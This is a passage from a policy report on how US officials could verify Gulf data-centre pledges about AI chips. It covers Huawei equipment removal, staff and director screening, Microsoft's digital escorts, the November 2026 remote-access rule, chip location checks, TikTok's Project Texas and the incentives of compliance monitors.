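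The FCC programme shows how long removal can take across an industry. Its main group is 126 applications from carriers that had two million or fewer customers when they applied. The FCC approved $4.98 billion in estimated costs, but Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion, or 38% of that. Carriers told the FCC that the shortfall made it hard to finish the removal work, or in some cases to start it.

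In December 2024, Congress passed a law letting the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC distributed the first of that money on 8 May 2025 and gave the carriers a year to finish. It has since repaid the loan with money from a sale of radio spectrum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

By mid-June 2026, a month after the deadline, carriers had certified completion for 53 of the 126 applications, or 42%. The figure was 13 in the previous report, six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Full funding and a firm deadline evidently helped, though some carriers may have waited until then to file their certificates. Only 12 applications had completed the closing process.

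Most of the other carriers received extensions after showing that the delay was not their fault. The FCC required a timeline and extra detail in their regular updates, and in March it refused two requests it found too vague. Level 3, a larger company outside the main group, has until May 2027 and received less than 30% of its estimated costs.

In the latest updates, about 35% of the carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. Smaller shares of carriers blamed labour shortages, bad weather and slow permits.

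### Clearing a data-centre group in a year or two

A wealthy data-centre group should be able to remove its racks faster than these carriers removed their antennas, because it has a few dozen buildings instead of towers scattered across the countryside and doesn't have to wait for Congress to fund the work. When the CSIS researchers visited in October 2024, ten months after Xiao's announcement, G42 was apparently well into removing its equipment.

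The shortage of replacements could be a bigger problem for a chip buyer. If the Huawei machines are AI servers, the best replacements may be the American chips that the company is asking for. Washington would want the old equipment removed before it ships the new chips, while the company would want the new chips running before it switches off the old equipment. The two sides could handle one building at a time. An approved auditor would certify that a site was clear, new chips would be installed there, and the company would move customers onto them from the next site so that it could be emptied. Because the company would receive more chips after clearing each site, it would have a reason to finish the removal.

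The pledge must also say which products count. In August 2026 the Trump administration was still drafting a ban on Chinese-made devices in data centres, according to *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres* (Stan, 2026), so the pledge could not simply cite an American rule. A ban on everything made in China would be far broader than a ban on Huawei, because many Western brands use Chinese factories. A list of named suppliers and their affiliates is easier to check, and officials can add to it.

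Subsidiaries and partners are likely to take longest to remove equipment and suppliers. The state telecoms operator e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in 2024, so a data centre that uses its network could still be linked to Huawei after G42 has removed Huawei equipment from its own racks. Each company in the group should sign its own inventory, and the pledge should cover any outside network that connects to the chips.

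After a company removes the last rack, officials still need to see what it buys. Humain's promise not to buy from Huawei concerns only future purchases. Sprint's agreement gave American officials a say before purchases, which is stronger than an audit afterwards but requires enough staff to answer quickly. For a foreign data-centre group, a reasonable compromise would be a list of pre-approved suppliers, prior approval for any other, and a quarterly copy of the purchase ledger. The auditor could compare the ledger with a new scan and a random sample of racks.

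## Screening staff, contractors and directors

Even after a company replaces its Huawei switches with American ones, a technician with the right password can copy a customer's AI model or let an outsider into the network. Security agreements therefore usually contain a personnel clause, which sets out whose backgrounds the company must check and who can overrule its choices.

### A screening clause from an undersea cable

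According to SubTel Forum, a trade magazine for the undersea cable industry, a review of eleven public agreements from 2020 and 2021 found that all of them required the operator to write a screening policy and send it to Team Telecom for approval. Google's subsidiary GU Holdings agreed to such a clause in April 2020, in an interim agreement signed twenty months before the final one on the Pacific Light cable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition to Adopt Conditions for Special Temporary Authority* (2020) includes the interim agreement's text.

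The clause covers anyone whose job could involve remote access to the cable's American equipment or its Taiwan route, and anyone responsible for securing them. The word "could" extends it to an administrator who has a password but has never used it.

GU Holdings carries out the checks itself or hires a firm that the three departments overseeing the agreement have approved. The checks must at least include a search of criminal and other public records, and whatever else the industry generally does to judge whether a person is trustworthy. Once officials approve the policy, the company has 30 days to send them the names of everyone it has screened, with each person's aliases, address, place of birth, passport numbers and any service for a foreign government.

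That list probably matters more than the company's own checks, because a company can find a criminal conviction but only a government can compare a name with intelligence files. The departments may object to anyone on the list, and GU Holdings must then cut off that person's access immediately. The clause doesn't require the departments to give a reason.

Anyone who enters the American facilities needs a screened escort at all times. GU Holdings logs the visits and tells the departments twice a year who has had physical access. Only department-approved administrators who hold US citizenship and no other may set up or shut down the Taiwan route remotely.

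The clause sets no interval for repeating the checks. GU Holdings reports changes to its policy every year, but an employee who passed in 2020 might never be checked again unless the policy required it. A letter of assurance from AT&T (2020) for a cable between Florida and the US Virgin Islands has the same gap, although it covers existing staff and contractors as well as new hires. A chip pledge should name an interval and the events that trigger a new check, such as a move to a more sensitive job.

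Companies also have to end people's access when they leave. An inspector can easily test this by comparing the payroll list of leavers with the accounts and door badges that still work. A log-in dated after someone's last day means the company left the account open or a colleague has the password.

A Gulf data-centre company could adopt most of these terms, but the list of names would be hard to obtain. It would tell American officials who runs another country's computing, and the host government might refuse to allow that. Criminal-record checks are also harder where many workers are migrants, because the company depends on police in their home countries.

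### When showing something counts as exporting it

Under BIS's regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, their employer has exported the design to China and may need a licence. Similarly, an Emirati company that lawfully holds the design and shows it to a Chinese employee has made a deemed re-export.

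BIS determines nationality by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats a Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian as Canadian. The State Department's rules for weapons technology count every citizenship the person has ever held. A pledge that limits access by "nationality" should therefore specify which definition it uses.

The deemed-export rule covers know-how and source code, so it is of limited use for chip pledges. A Chinese citizen who replaces a failed server, or runs a program on it, does not normally learn how to design or make the chip inside. To keep Chinese nationals away from the machines themselves, the US government has to require it in a licence condition or a pledge.

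### KAUST's supercomputer

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a Saudi research university, has published unusually detailed rules for a Gulf computing centre that holds American licences. Its *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) covers a smaller cluster called Ibex and the part of the Shaheen III supercomputer that runs on ordinary processors.

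KAUST's rules do not ban Chinese nationals. The university admits its own authorised staff and students, along with outside organisations and people from two groups of countries, one of which includes China and Russia. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are in neither group. KAUST bars anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American blacklists. There is a narrow exception for people and organisations that are only on the list's "unverified" part. KAUST also forbids military, intelligence and weapons work.

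A person's university affiliation matters mainly if the university is on a blacklist such as the US Entity List. An outside organisation must sign an application before its people can use Shaheen III, KAUST's supercomputer, and KAUST checks both the organisation and the users. Beihang University in Beijing is on the Entity List, so a Beihang team should fail. A Beihang graduate whom KAUST has hired would pass, because the list names the university and not its alumni.

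KAUST also disables Shaheen accounts after 60 days without use and requires project leaders to report on their work at least every three months. An auditor could compare those reports with the programs each project ran.

Washington's requirements are harder to establish. The rules refer repeatedly to licence conditions without reproducing them, so outsiders cannot tell which limits came from BIS and which from the university's own caution. The rules also predate the most powerful part of the machine, its 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips. KAUST announced in *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) that it had taken ownership of these chips in full compliance with BIS's conditions, but it did not list the conditions.

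GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China* reports that KAUST's president, Edward Byrne, signalled soon after his appointment that the university would cut its Chinese ties if they endangered its supply of American chips. No published licence term requires the university to do so. The plainest nationality ban in the Gulf, G42's bar on Chinese nationals in its data centres, is known only from the company's own description.

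### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The Defense Department's rules let only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents work with its most sensitive unclassified data.

Microsoft relied on engineers in China, India and the European Union. Indy Crowley, the manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that officials had raised the idea of hiring Americans for the work, but that this would have cost too much. Microsoft instead used "digital escorts" in the United States who had security clearances. An engineer in China took on a repair, joined a video call with an escort and sent the commands, which the escort entered into the Pentagon's system.

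The engineer never logged in, so Microsoft could maintain that its foreign staff had no direct access, but the engineer still decided what the system would do. Escorts often lacked the skill to judge the commands they were pasting. One contractor's job advert offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, conceded that an escort would not notice a malicious script with a harmless name. Federal guidance on maintenance by uncleared workers had called for "technically qualified" escorts. Microsoft's arrangement therefore fitted the citizenship rule better than the guidance on supervision.

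Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the idea, said training and audit logs kept the remaining risk minimal. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers attacked the system, though ProPublica notes that this would be hard to know.

People inside the project had warned Microsoft, but the public learned of it through a former contractor, Tom Schiller. ProPublica reporter Renee Dudley searched for the term "digital escort" and found a job advert that closely matched his account.

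Microsoft said it had told the government about its escort arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the security plan the company submitted in February 2025. The 125-page plan describes escorts for "non-screened personnel" but does not mention China or foreign engineers, so an official could have assumed the term meant Americans awaiting clearance. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, blamed officials' failure to ask "the perfect question".

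Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon work that July. In September the Pentagon limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required technically qualified escorts. According to ProPublica, companies must also keep logs that identify the escort and the foreign worker, the worker's country and the commands they ran.

Congress followed in December with a ban on direct or indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica describes it as covering people based in those countries. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a summary for government contractors, describes it as covering their citizens, even when Americans supervise them. A rule based only on location would miss a Chinese citizen in Munich, and one based only on citizenship would miss a German in Shanghai. A pledge can cover both people, and it can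 define access to include giving instructions that someone else carries out.

Microsoft might read its own agreement with G42 just as narrowly, so the wording of that unpublished text matters.

### Passports, roles and logs

An inspector can apply a nationality test in minutes by checking a passport, and will get the same answer every time. There is also a security argument for the test. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens would find it difficult to refuse a direct request from the security services. The same concern lay behind the dispute over ByteDance employees' access to TikTok users' data. But the pressure is probably greatest on people who live in China or have family there, and nationality is only a rough indicator of either.

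A nationality test also misses people whom a foreign intelligence service recruits with money or blackmail. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer and a US citizen, was sentenced in 2019 to 20 years in prison for conspiring to pass defence secrets to a Chinese agent.

How much a nationality test achieves depends on how much riskier the excluded group is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a data centre has 1,000 staff, including 50 Chinese nationals, and that one in 1,000 of the Chinese staff would leak secrets to Beijing, against one in 10,000 of the others. The expected number of leakers is 0.05 among the Chinese staff (50 × 0.001) and 0.095 among the rest (950 × 0.0001). Excluding all 50 would remove about a third of the risk, and there is a 95% chance that none of them would have leaked anything. If the Chinese staff were a hundred times as risky as their colleagues, the same ban would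 remove 84% of the risk. There are no published figures on which case is closer to the truth.

American employers who apply export rules too broadly can also break the law. Under those rules, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum count as "U.S. persons" alongside citizens, and may see controlled technology without a licence. According to a 2023 U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors*, GM had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before hiring them. GM paid $365,000 and agreed to separate its export checks from its work-permission checks.

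The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export law as a reason to hire only citizens and permanent residents (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring*). SpaceX won an injunction by arguing that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional. The government dropped the case in early 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped*, 2025), before any ruling on whether SpaceX had discriminated.

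The anti-discrimination law makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. A company is therefore safer if the agreement itself restricts hiring by citizenship than if its managers add that restriction out of caution. The law would matter little to G42's hiring in Abu Dhabi but could matter a good deal if G42 became a "U.S. company" and recruited in America.

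Critics of nationality tests reply that a clause should restrict access by role and monitor what people do. Few employees need the power to change a whole system, and the company can require two people to approve each major change. It can also store activity logs where the people being logged cannot alter them. These controls apply equally to a Chinese national, a bribed American and an intruder with a stolen password.

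Logs help only if someone who understands them reads them. Microsoft had logs, and the escorts watched every session. A sensible clause would require citizenship only for the few posts that control the whole system, apply role limits and logging to everyone, and have an outside engineer review a sample of sessions.

### Directors with a past

Directors rarely handle servers, but they can choose suppliers, approve customers and read audit reports. The Treasury's draft test for directors and officers, based on nationality and location, would catch a Chinese citizen who left China at age five but miss an American who spent ten years running a Chinese state company's overseas business. An inspector has to check past jobs to find the American.

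| Past link | Evidence an inspector can seek | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Directorship or shareholding | Company registers, including old filings | Posts in places with closed registers; seats held through a nominee |
| Job at a Chinese company | Contracts, tax records and a reference from the employer | Unpaid advice; an employer that will not answer |
| Degree or research post | The university's confirmation; the affiliation printed on published papers | What the person worked on |
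| Government or military service | The person's own declaration; press reports | Almost anything the foreign government keeps secret |
| Former citizenship | Naturalisation papers and old passports | Family or friends who still live there |

It is usually easier to prove that a link existed than that it has ended. Registers can be surprisingly useful, as they were for the reporters who investigated Northern Minerals' shareholders. But a register that gives the date a director resigned cannot show whether the director still takes calls from a former employer.

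Drafters can remove some of that doubt by requiring each director to certify a list of past positions. They can also bar anyone who has worked for a blacklisted company in the past five years, or keep a director with old ties out of decisions about chips and customers. A government-approved security director adds oversight, but only if the seat is filled. CFIUS has fined a company whose shareholders left it vacant.

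These checks don't work well on an owner. If a clause like Google's covered G42's directors, Sheikh Tahnoon would have to declare that he serves a foreign government as the UAE's national security adviser. American officials would then have to decide whether to object to him while bargaining with his government.

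## Checking who hosts and who uses the computing power

A company that has vetted its staff and removed its Chinese equipment can still rent its chips to a Chinese developer. A rental involves no shipment of goods or change in shareholders, so an inspector has to look for it in contracts, payments and computer logs, most of which the company keeps itself.

### Who controls what in a data centre

Several companies may share one data centre. In the UAE, G42 and its subsidiary Khazna built a data centre for Microsoft, which rents computing power to customers, some of whom sell services to customers of their own. A pledge that no Chinese company will have access to the chips has to bind whichever of these companies could provide that access. BIS faced the same problem when it designed an approval scheme for data centres. Its guidance told applicants that the owner of the computing hardware should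 apply, and this is often not the company that owns the building.

An inspector has five separate things to establish, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

| What to establish | What an inspector can check remotely | On site | From logs and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A signed reply from each chip, timed over the network | Serial numbers in the racks | Shipping and repair records |
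| Who operates the building | Company and land registers | Who holds the keys and staffs the control room | Door records, maintenance contracts |
| Who has administrator rights | Very little | The live list of accounts, compared with the list of vetted staff | Past log-ins and changes to the system |
| Who the customers are | Company registers and blacklists | Contracts, identity papers and bills | Payments, log-in addresses, new accounts |
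| What the customers run | Almost nothing | Whatever is running that day | Jobs, chips used and hours |

Administrator rights deserve the most attention, because an administrator can open a customer account, read stored files and sometimes delete the record of having done so. Administrators may work on a different continent from the data center. The Pentagon, for example, found that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. An inspector should ask to see the account list on a live screen, because the company can edit a printout beforehand.

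The customers' work is the hardest thing to check. A host normally has records of how many chips a customer used, for how long and with how much electricity, and can often use them to tell training from everyday use. Training a large model keeps many linked chips busy at a steady level for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' waking hours. But the records don't show whether a model will recommend products or help design a missile. To find out, the host would have to read the customer's files, which cloud contracts usually forbid. The encryption that protects a customer's model from theft also hides it from inspectors. It is better to base the pledge on things the host can count, such as chips, hours and the size of a linked cluster, and to treat the customer's declared purpose as supporting evidence.

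### The November 2026 rule

Until last month, American law placed few requirements on foreign hosts regarding their customers. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 put cloud computing outside its rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS saw no export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, so long as they could not download it or obtain any controlled technology. Computing power was a service, whereas BIS controlled goods, software and know-how.

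BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this for large rentals from 19 November. BIS released the document with an unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. BIS (2026) says the aim was to stop the use of remote computing in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions.

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000 across the chips. BIS will decide applications case by case.

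The legal duty still applies to the chips, not to the rental of computing power, so the old position on cloud computing partly survives. But the duty continues after delivery. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data centre starts serving Chinese firms above the threshold a year after the chips arrived, that change of use also needs a licence, even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the duty either. Under the ordinary export rules, a foreign product with only a small share of American parts can fall outside BIS's control, but that allowance doesn't apply here.

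In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. The duty to investigate is therefore wider than the ban. A customer headquartered in Jakarta with a 40% Chinese shareholder may need no licence, but the host should know about the shareholder.

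The limit applies to the combined computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one. Suppose a company has two sites and rents 500 Nvidia H100 chips at each to Chinese firms. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the sites are networked in this way, the total is 15.8 million and the company needs a licence.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

At a TPP of roughly 15,800 each, it takes about 760 H100s to pass the threshold. Newer chips reach it in far smaller numbers.

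| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| The strongest chip eligible under the January 2026 rule on sales to China | just under 21,000 | 572 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, used in GB300 systems (2025) | about 60,000 | about 200 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | about 140,000 | 86 |

The figures for Blackwell Ultra and Rubin come from Nvidia's advertised speeds for 4-bit arithmetic (15,000 and 35,000 trillion operations a second), so the official values may differ a little.

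A Chinese firm can still do serious work while staying under the threshold. 758 H100s running for a year at a third of their peak speed would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly two-fifths of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The allowance is also a very small part of a large host's business, which makes it easy to miss. G42, for example, had permission to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, and 200 of them are 0.6% of that total. Finding a rental of that size takes complete customer records, because a visitor to the data center would not notice it.

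TPP measures computing capacity without accounting for time, whereas a host bills by the hour. A pledge could usefully limit both capacity and hours of use. It should also specify whether the limit applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together, since BIS's introduction to the rule sometimes refers to "an entity" and sometimes to "companies".

### Deadlines, exemptions and early effects

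A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Without one, it must stop serving them or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so the threshold may still change. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable, and operators have a reason to say so in their comments.

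BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers, because it judged that they don't pose the same threat. This exemption will be difficult to enforce because a host would have to know what its customer runs, which is the hardest thing for it to see. A large online retailer, for example, may train recommenders and chatbots on the same kind of chip. A careful host would give recommender customers a separate cluster and keep the records that justify the exemption.

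*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, collects early signs that the market was taking the rule seriously. The Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. These are second-hand reports from the rule's first two weeks, and some of the effect must come from the new licence requirement for the four countries. The exemption in those countries for buyers with an American parent depends on monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

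According to the same analysis, Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials can inspect those sites and demand their records, but a rule about risky customers is incomplete if it leaves out the United States, the country with the most chips. A Gulf company asked to give up Chinese tenants might reasonably object to that exemption.

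### Screening customers

The fullest published model for a customer-screening promise is the January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter of those chips must make a series of certifications to have its application reviewed case by case. Several concern people who will use the chips over a network:

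- The exporter obtains the recipient's written procedures for checking customers and sends them to BIS.
- It lists every intended remote customer that is located in one of eight places (Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) or whose ultimate parent is based there.
- It confirms that no military user or blacklisted company will get remote access.
- If the recipient rents out computing power, it must not pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user whom the exporter hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

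The clause on weights is the most inventive part. A customer who trains a model on rented chips can take the model and run it elsewhere, so a control that ends with the rental does not cover the rental's most valuable product. But the clause is very hard to check, because weights are a computer file and the host may never see the customer copy it.

The exporter makes these certifications about the recipient's business, largely on the recipient's word. BIS promises to confirm relevant parts "using any methods it deems appropriate". An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, but it tests the chips' performance and does not check the customers. The list also covers only rentals of raw computing power, so a company that uses a finished AI service running on the chips does not have to appear on it.

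*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that the January rule could allow the sale of about 890,000 chips. It concludes that controlling who uses the chips, or for what, is not feasible, so the sales will also help prohibited military users. This objection is strongest inside China, where American inspectors have little access. It is weaker for a data centre in the Gulf, whose owner wants more chips next year and whose government has promised to cooperate.

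Even there, customer screening has limits. The host takes a new customer's registration papers, traces its owners to an ultimate parent, compares every name with the blacklists, asks what the computing is for, and checks that the money comes from the customer. Each step depends on the one before, and the ownership step is the weakest, for the same reasons that Megaspeed was hard to trace. If the customer resells computing power, the host can be dealing with an honest reseller and still not know the user. The November rule covers "indirect" access for that reason. A pledge can go further and require resellers to apply the same checks, name their large customers to the host, and open their files to the same auditor.

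A customer's ownership can also change after it signs. A Chinese company could buy a Singapore start-up in its second year as a customer, so the host should repeat the ownership check at fixed intervals and whenever the customer's use rises sharply. An audit could sensibly begin with the ten largest accounts and every account whose chip-hours have doubled since the last visit.

American officials had earlier tried to reward hosts for good screening. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let the agency approve a data centre in advance instead of licensing each shipment. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide scheme that BIS never enforced, would have tied such approvals to security standards modelled on those for the US government's cloud suppliers. With that scheme gone, no published American standard specifies how thorough a Gulf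 host's screening must be.

### What G42 and Cerebras have disclosed

G42's answer is its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment. The safeguards G42 has described, including customer screening, cover the building, the staff and the customers. The monitoring system it announced in February 2026 would also cover the chips.

This design is sensible and covers more than most commercial hosts attempt, but the evidence that it works comes almost entirely from G42. To judge it, an outsider would want to know how many customers the company has turned away, whether it checks a customer's shareholders and lenders as well as its headquarters, and whether a sales manager can overrule a refusal. G42 could publish all of this without helping an intruder.

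Disclosures by G42's suppliers to their investors are another source. G42 has been both a shareholder in Cerebras and its main customer. When Cerebras filed for a stock-market listing in September 2024, it disclosed that G42 had provided 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. It also warned that it needed American export licences to ship its systems to the UAE. Securities law obliges a company to describe risks that matter to investors, and dependence on a licence for most of its revenue is plainly one of them. Such filings can therefore give outsiders initial information about conditions that BIS and the buyer keep private, much as Sprint's accounts confirmed the government's say over its suppliers.

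The figures also matter for how far Washington can rely on exporters to police their customers. A supplier that earns more than four-fifths of its revenue from one buyer could lose most of that revenue by reporting the buyer's breaches.

### Asking a chip where it is

Customer records don't help if the chips have been moved out of the data center. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of its evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first shipped them. Both figures include ordinary, unrestricted servers, so the gap doesn't directly measure smuggled AI chips. The high average price of the servers arriving through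 Malaysia and Indonesia is better evidence, though still indirect.

Location verification would let a chip report its own position, roughly. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and times the round trip. The signature identifies the chip. The time limits how far away it can be, because light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways:

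distance in kilometres ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. The nearest part of China is roughly 2,500 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in China. Routers and winding cables add delay, so the chip may be closer than 400 kilometres, but it can't be farther away.

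The method can therefore rule out distant countries but is poor at locating chips more precisely. The 400-kilometre circle around Abu Dhabi also includes Qatar and part of Iran. More servers in different places narrow the area, but timing won't distinguish two buildings in the same city, so an inspector still has to read a chip's serial number to confirm that it is in the building named on the licence. A missing reply proves little, since the server may be switched off for repairs. A clause should set how many missed replies lead to a visit and how soon the visit must happen.

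A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Abu Dhabi sends the same reply to a location check whether the user is an Emirati hospital or a developer in Hangzhou. Location checks can help verify a promise not to pass the chips on, but they can't replace customer records.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House followed with a companion bill. The act would require location verification on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

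Nvidia opposed building remote shut-off switches into chips, saying they would be a gift to hackers, but in December 2025 it confirmed that it had developed software that can estimate a chip's location. Customers choose whether to install it. An honest data-centre operator might do so to keep track of its own stock, but the buyers officials worry about most are the least likely to volunteer. A pledge could therefore include a promise to install the software and let BIS or an auditor see the results.

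Some foreign governments will object to any chip that sends information to an American company. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its products contained back doors. G42's February plan suggests that Abu Dhabi objects less. As a compromise, the host country could run the timing servers and give American officials the signed replies to check for themselves.

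### Project Texas

TikTok has been the longest and most expensive test of hosting by an outside partner. CFIUS began examining ByteDance's purchase of the American app Musical.ly in 2019, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business in 2020. The company spent the next two years negotiating an alternative. It gave CFIUS a final draft agreement in August 2022 and began carrying out much of it without waiting for a signature, which it said cost more than $2 billion.

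Under Project Texas, TikTok would store Americans' data in the cloud of Oracle, an American company. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would control access to the data, and CFIUS could approve or reject its directors. Oracle would monitor traffic in and out, inspect the source code, and build the app itself from the inspected code so that nobody could slip in a change afterwards. A second outside inspector would also review the code. If TikTok broke certain terms, the government could have the service suspended in the United States.

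The design covered the five layers above very thoroughly. It specified where the data was stored, who ran the machines, who held the accounts and what software ran. It also gave an outside company the means to check, but difficulties still came from the people and the code.

In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings of more than 80 internal TikTok meetings, in which staff said engineers in China had access to American users' data between September 2021 and January 2022. One director said a "Master Admin" in Beijing could see everything. This was before the move to Oracle, so it is evidence of the problem the plan had to fix rather than of the plan's failure. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees, two of them in China, had obtained data on American journalists while trying to find the source of leaks, and it dismissed four people.

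A Wall Street Journal investigation in January 2024 is more damaging because the new subsidiary was already operating by then. Managers sometimes told its staff to share data with colleagues elsewhere in the company, including ByteDance employees, without going through official channels. Engineers in Beijing also changed the recommendation algorithm so often that the American team struggled to check every change. TikTok disputed the wider conclusion that its safeguards didn't work, but the episode illustrates how a well-built barrier weakens when people on both sides work for the same owner and need each other to do their jobs.

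The government told the federal appeals court in Washington that TikTok's source code contained about two billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated a full review would take three years. The code would keep changing during that time, so the reviewers could never finish.

Officials had turned the draft down by early 2023 and asked for a sale instead. In court, they said they didn't trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that the government or Oracle could see enough to catch a breach. They also objected that the draft let some data keep flowing to China and left TikTok dependent on engineers there. TikTok replied that the government had stopped negotiating without explaining what was wrong with the text, and that the draft's last resort, suspending the service, was as strong a penalty as any agreement could contain. That is a fair point, but a penalty works only if someone discovers the breach.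 The appeals court accepted the government's judgement in December 2024, when it upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law a month later.

A chip host would be easier to check in one respect, because confirming how many chips each customer rented doesn't require reading the customers' code. But Oracle was an outside company in the United States monitoring data on its own machines, whereas Microsoft, the nearest equivalent in Abu Dhabi, owns part of G42 and has only the audit rights that an unpublished agreement gives it.

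In January 2026 ByteDance handed TikTok's American data protection, algorithm security and content moderation to a new joint venture. Oracle, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled, and also kept the advertising and online-shopping businesses. Oracle, which now owns part of the venture, still hosts its data and checks its software. The venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, but ByteDance licenses the algorithm to it, and critics have asked whether that complies with a law that forbids the two companies to cooperate on running a recommendation algorithm.

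## Who does the monitoring, and how much they can see

The people who could carry out these checks range from the company's own staff to American officers at the nearest embassy. Most of them either earn money from the company or have little time to monitor it.

| Monitor | Right of access | Who pays | Reports to | Reason to look away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's compliance or security officer | Whatever the job covers, every day | The company | Managers and, under an agreement, US agencies | Salary, career and colleagues |
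| Security director | Board papers and meetings | The company | US agencies and the board | Loyalty to fellow directors; shareholders may be able to remove them |
| Third-party monitor or auditor | What the agreement and the work plan allow | The company | US agencies, and usually the company too | Wants to keep the contract |
| Lead US agency | The agreement's inspection clause | US taxpayers | The committee that made the deal, and Congress | Too many agreements; a breach makes its own deal look bad |
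| BIS officer abroad | Consent of the company and the host government | US taxpayers | BIS headquarters | A long list of other checks; the embassy's relations with the host |
| Host government | Its own laws | Its own taxpayers | Its ministers | Wants the chips and the investment; may own the company |
| Commercial partner, such as Microsoft | Its contract and its own systems | The partner | Its own managers, and Washington if it must | Revenue, and sometimes a shareholding |

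### Monitors the company pays

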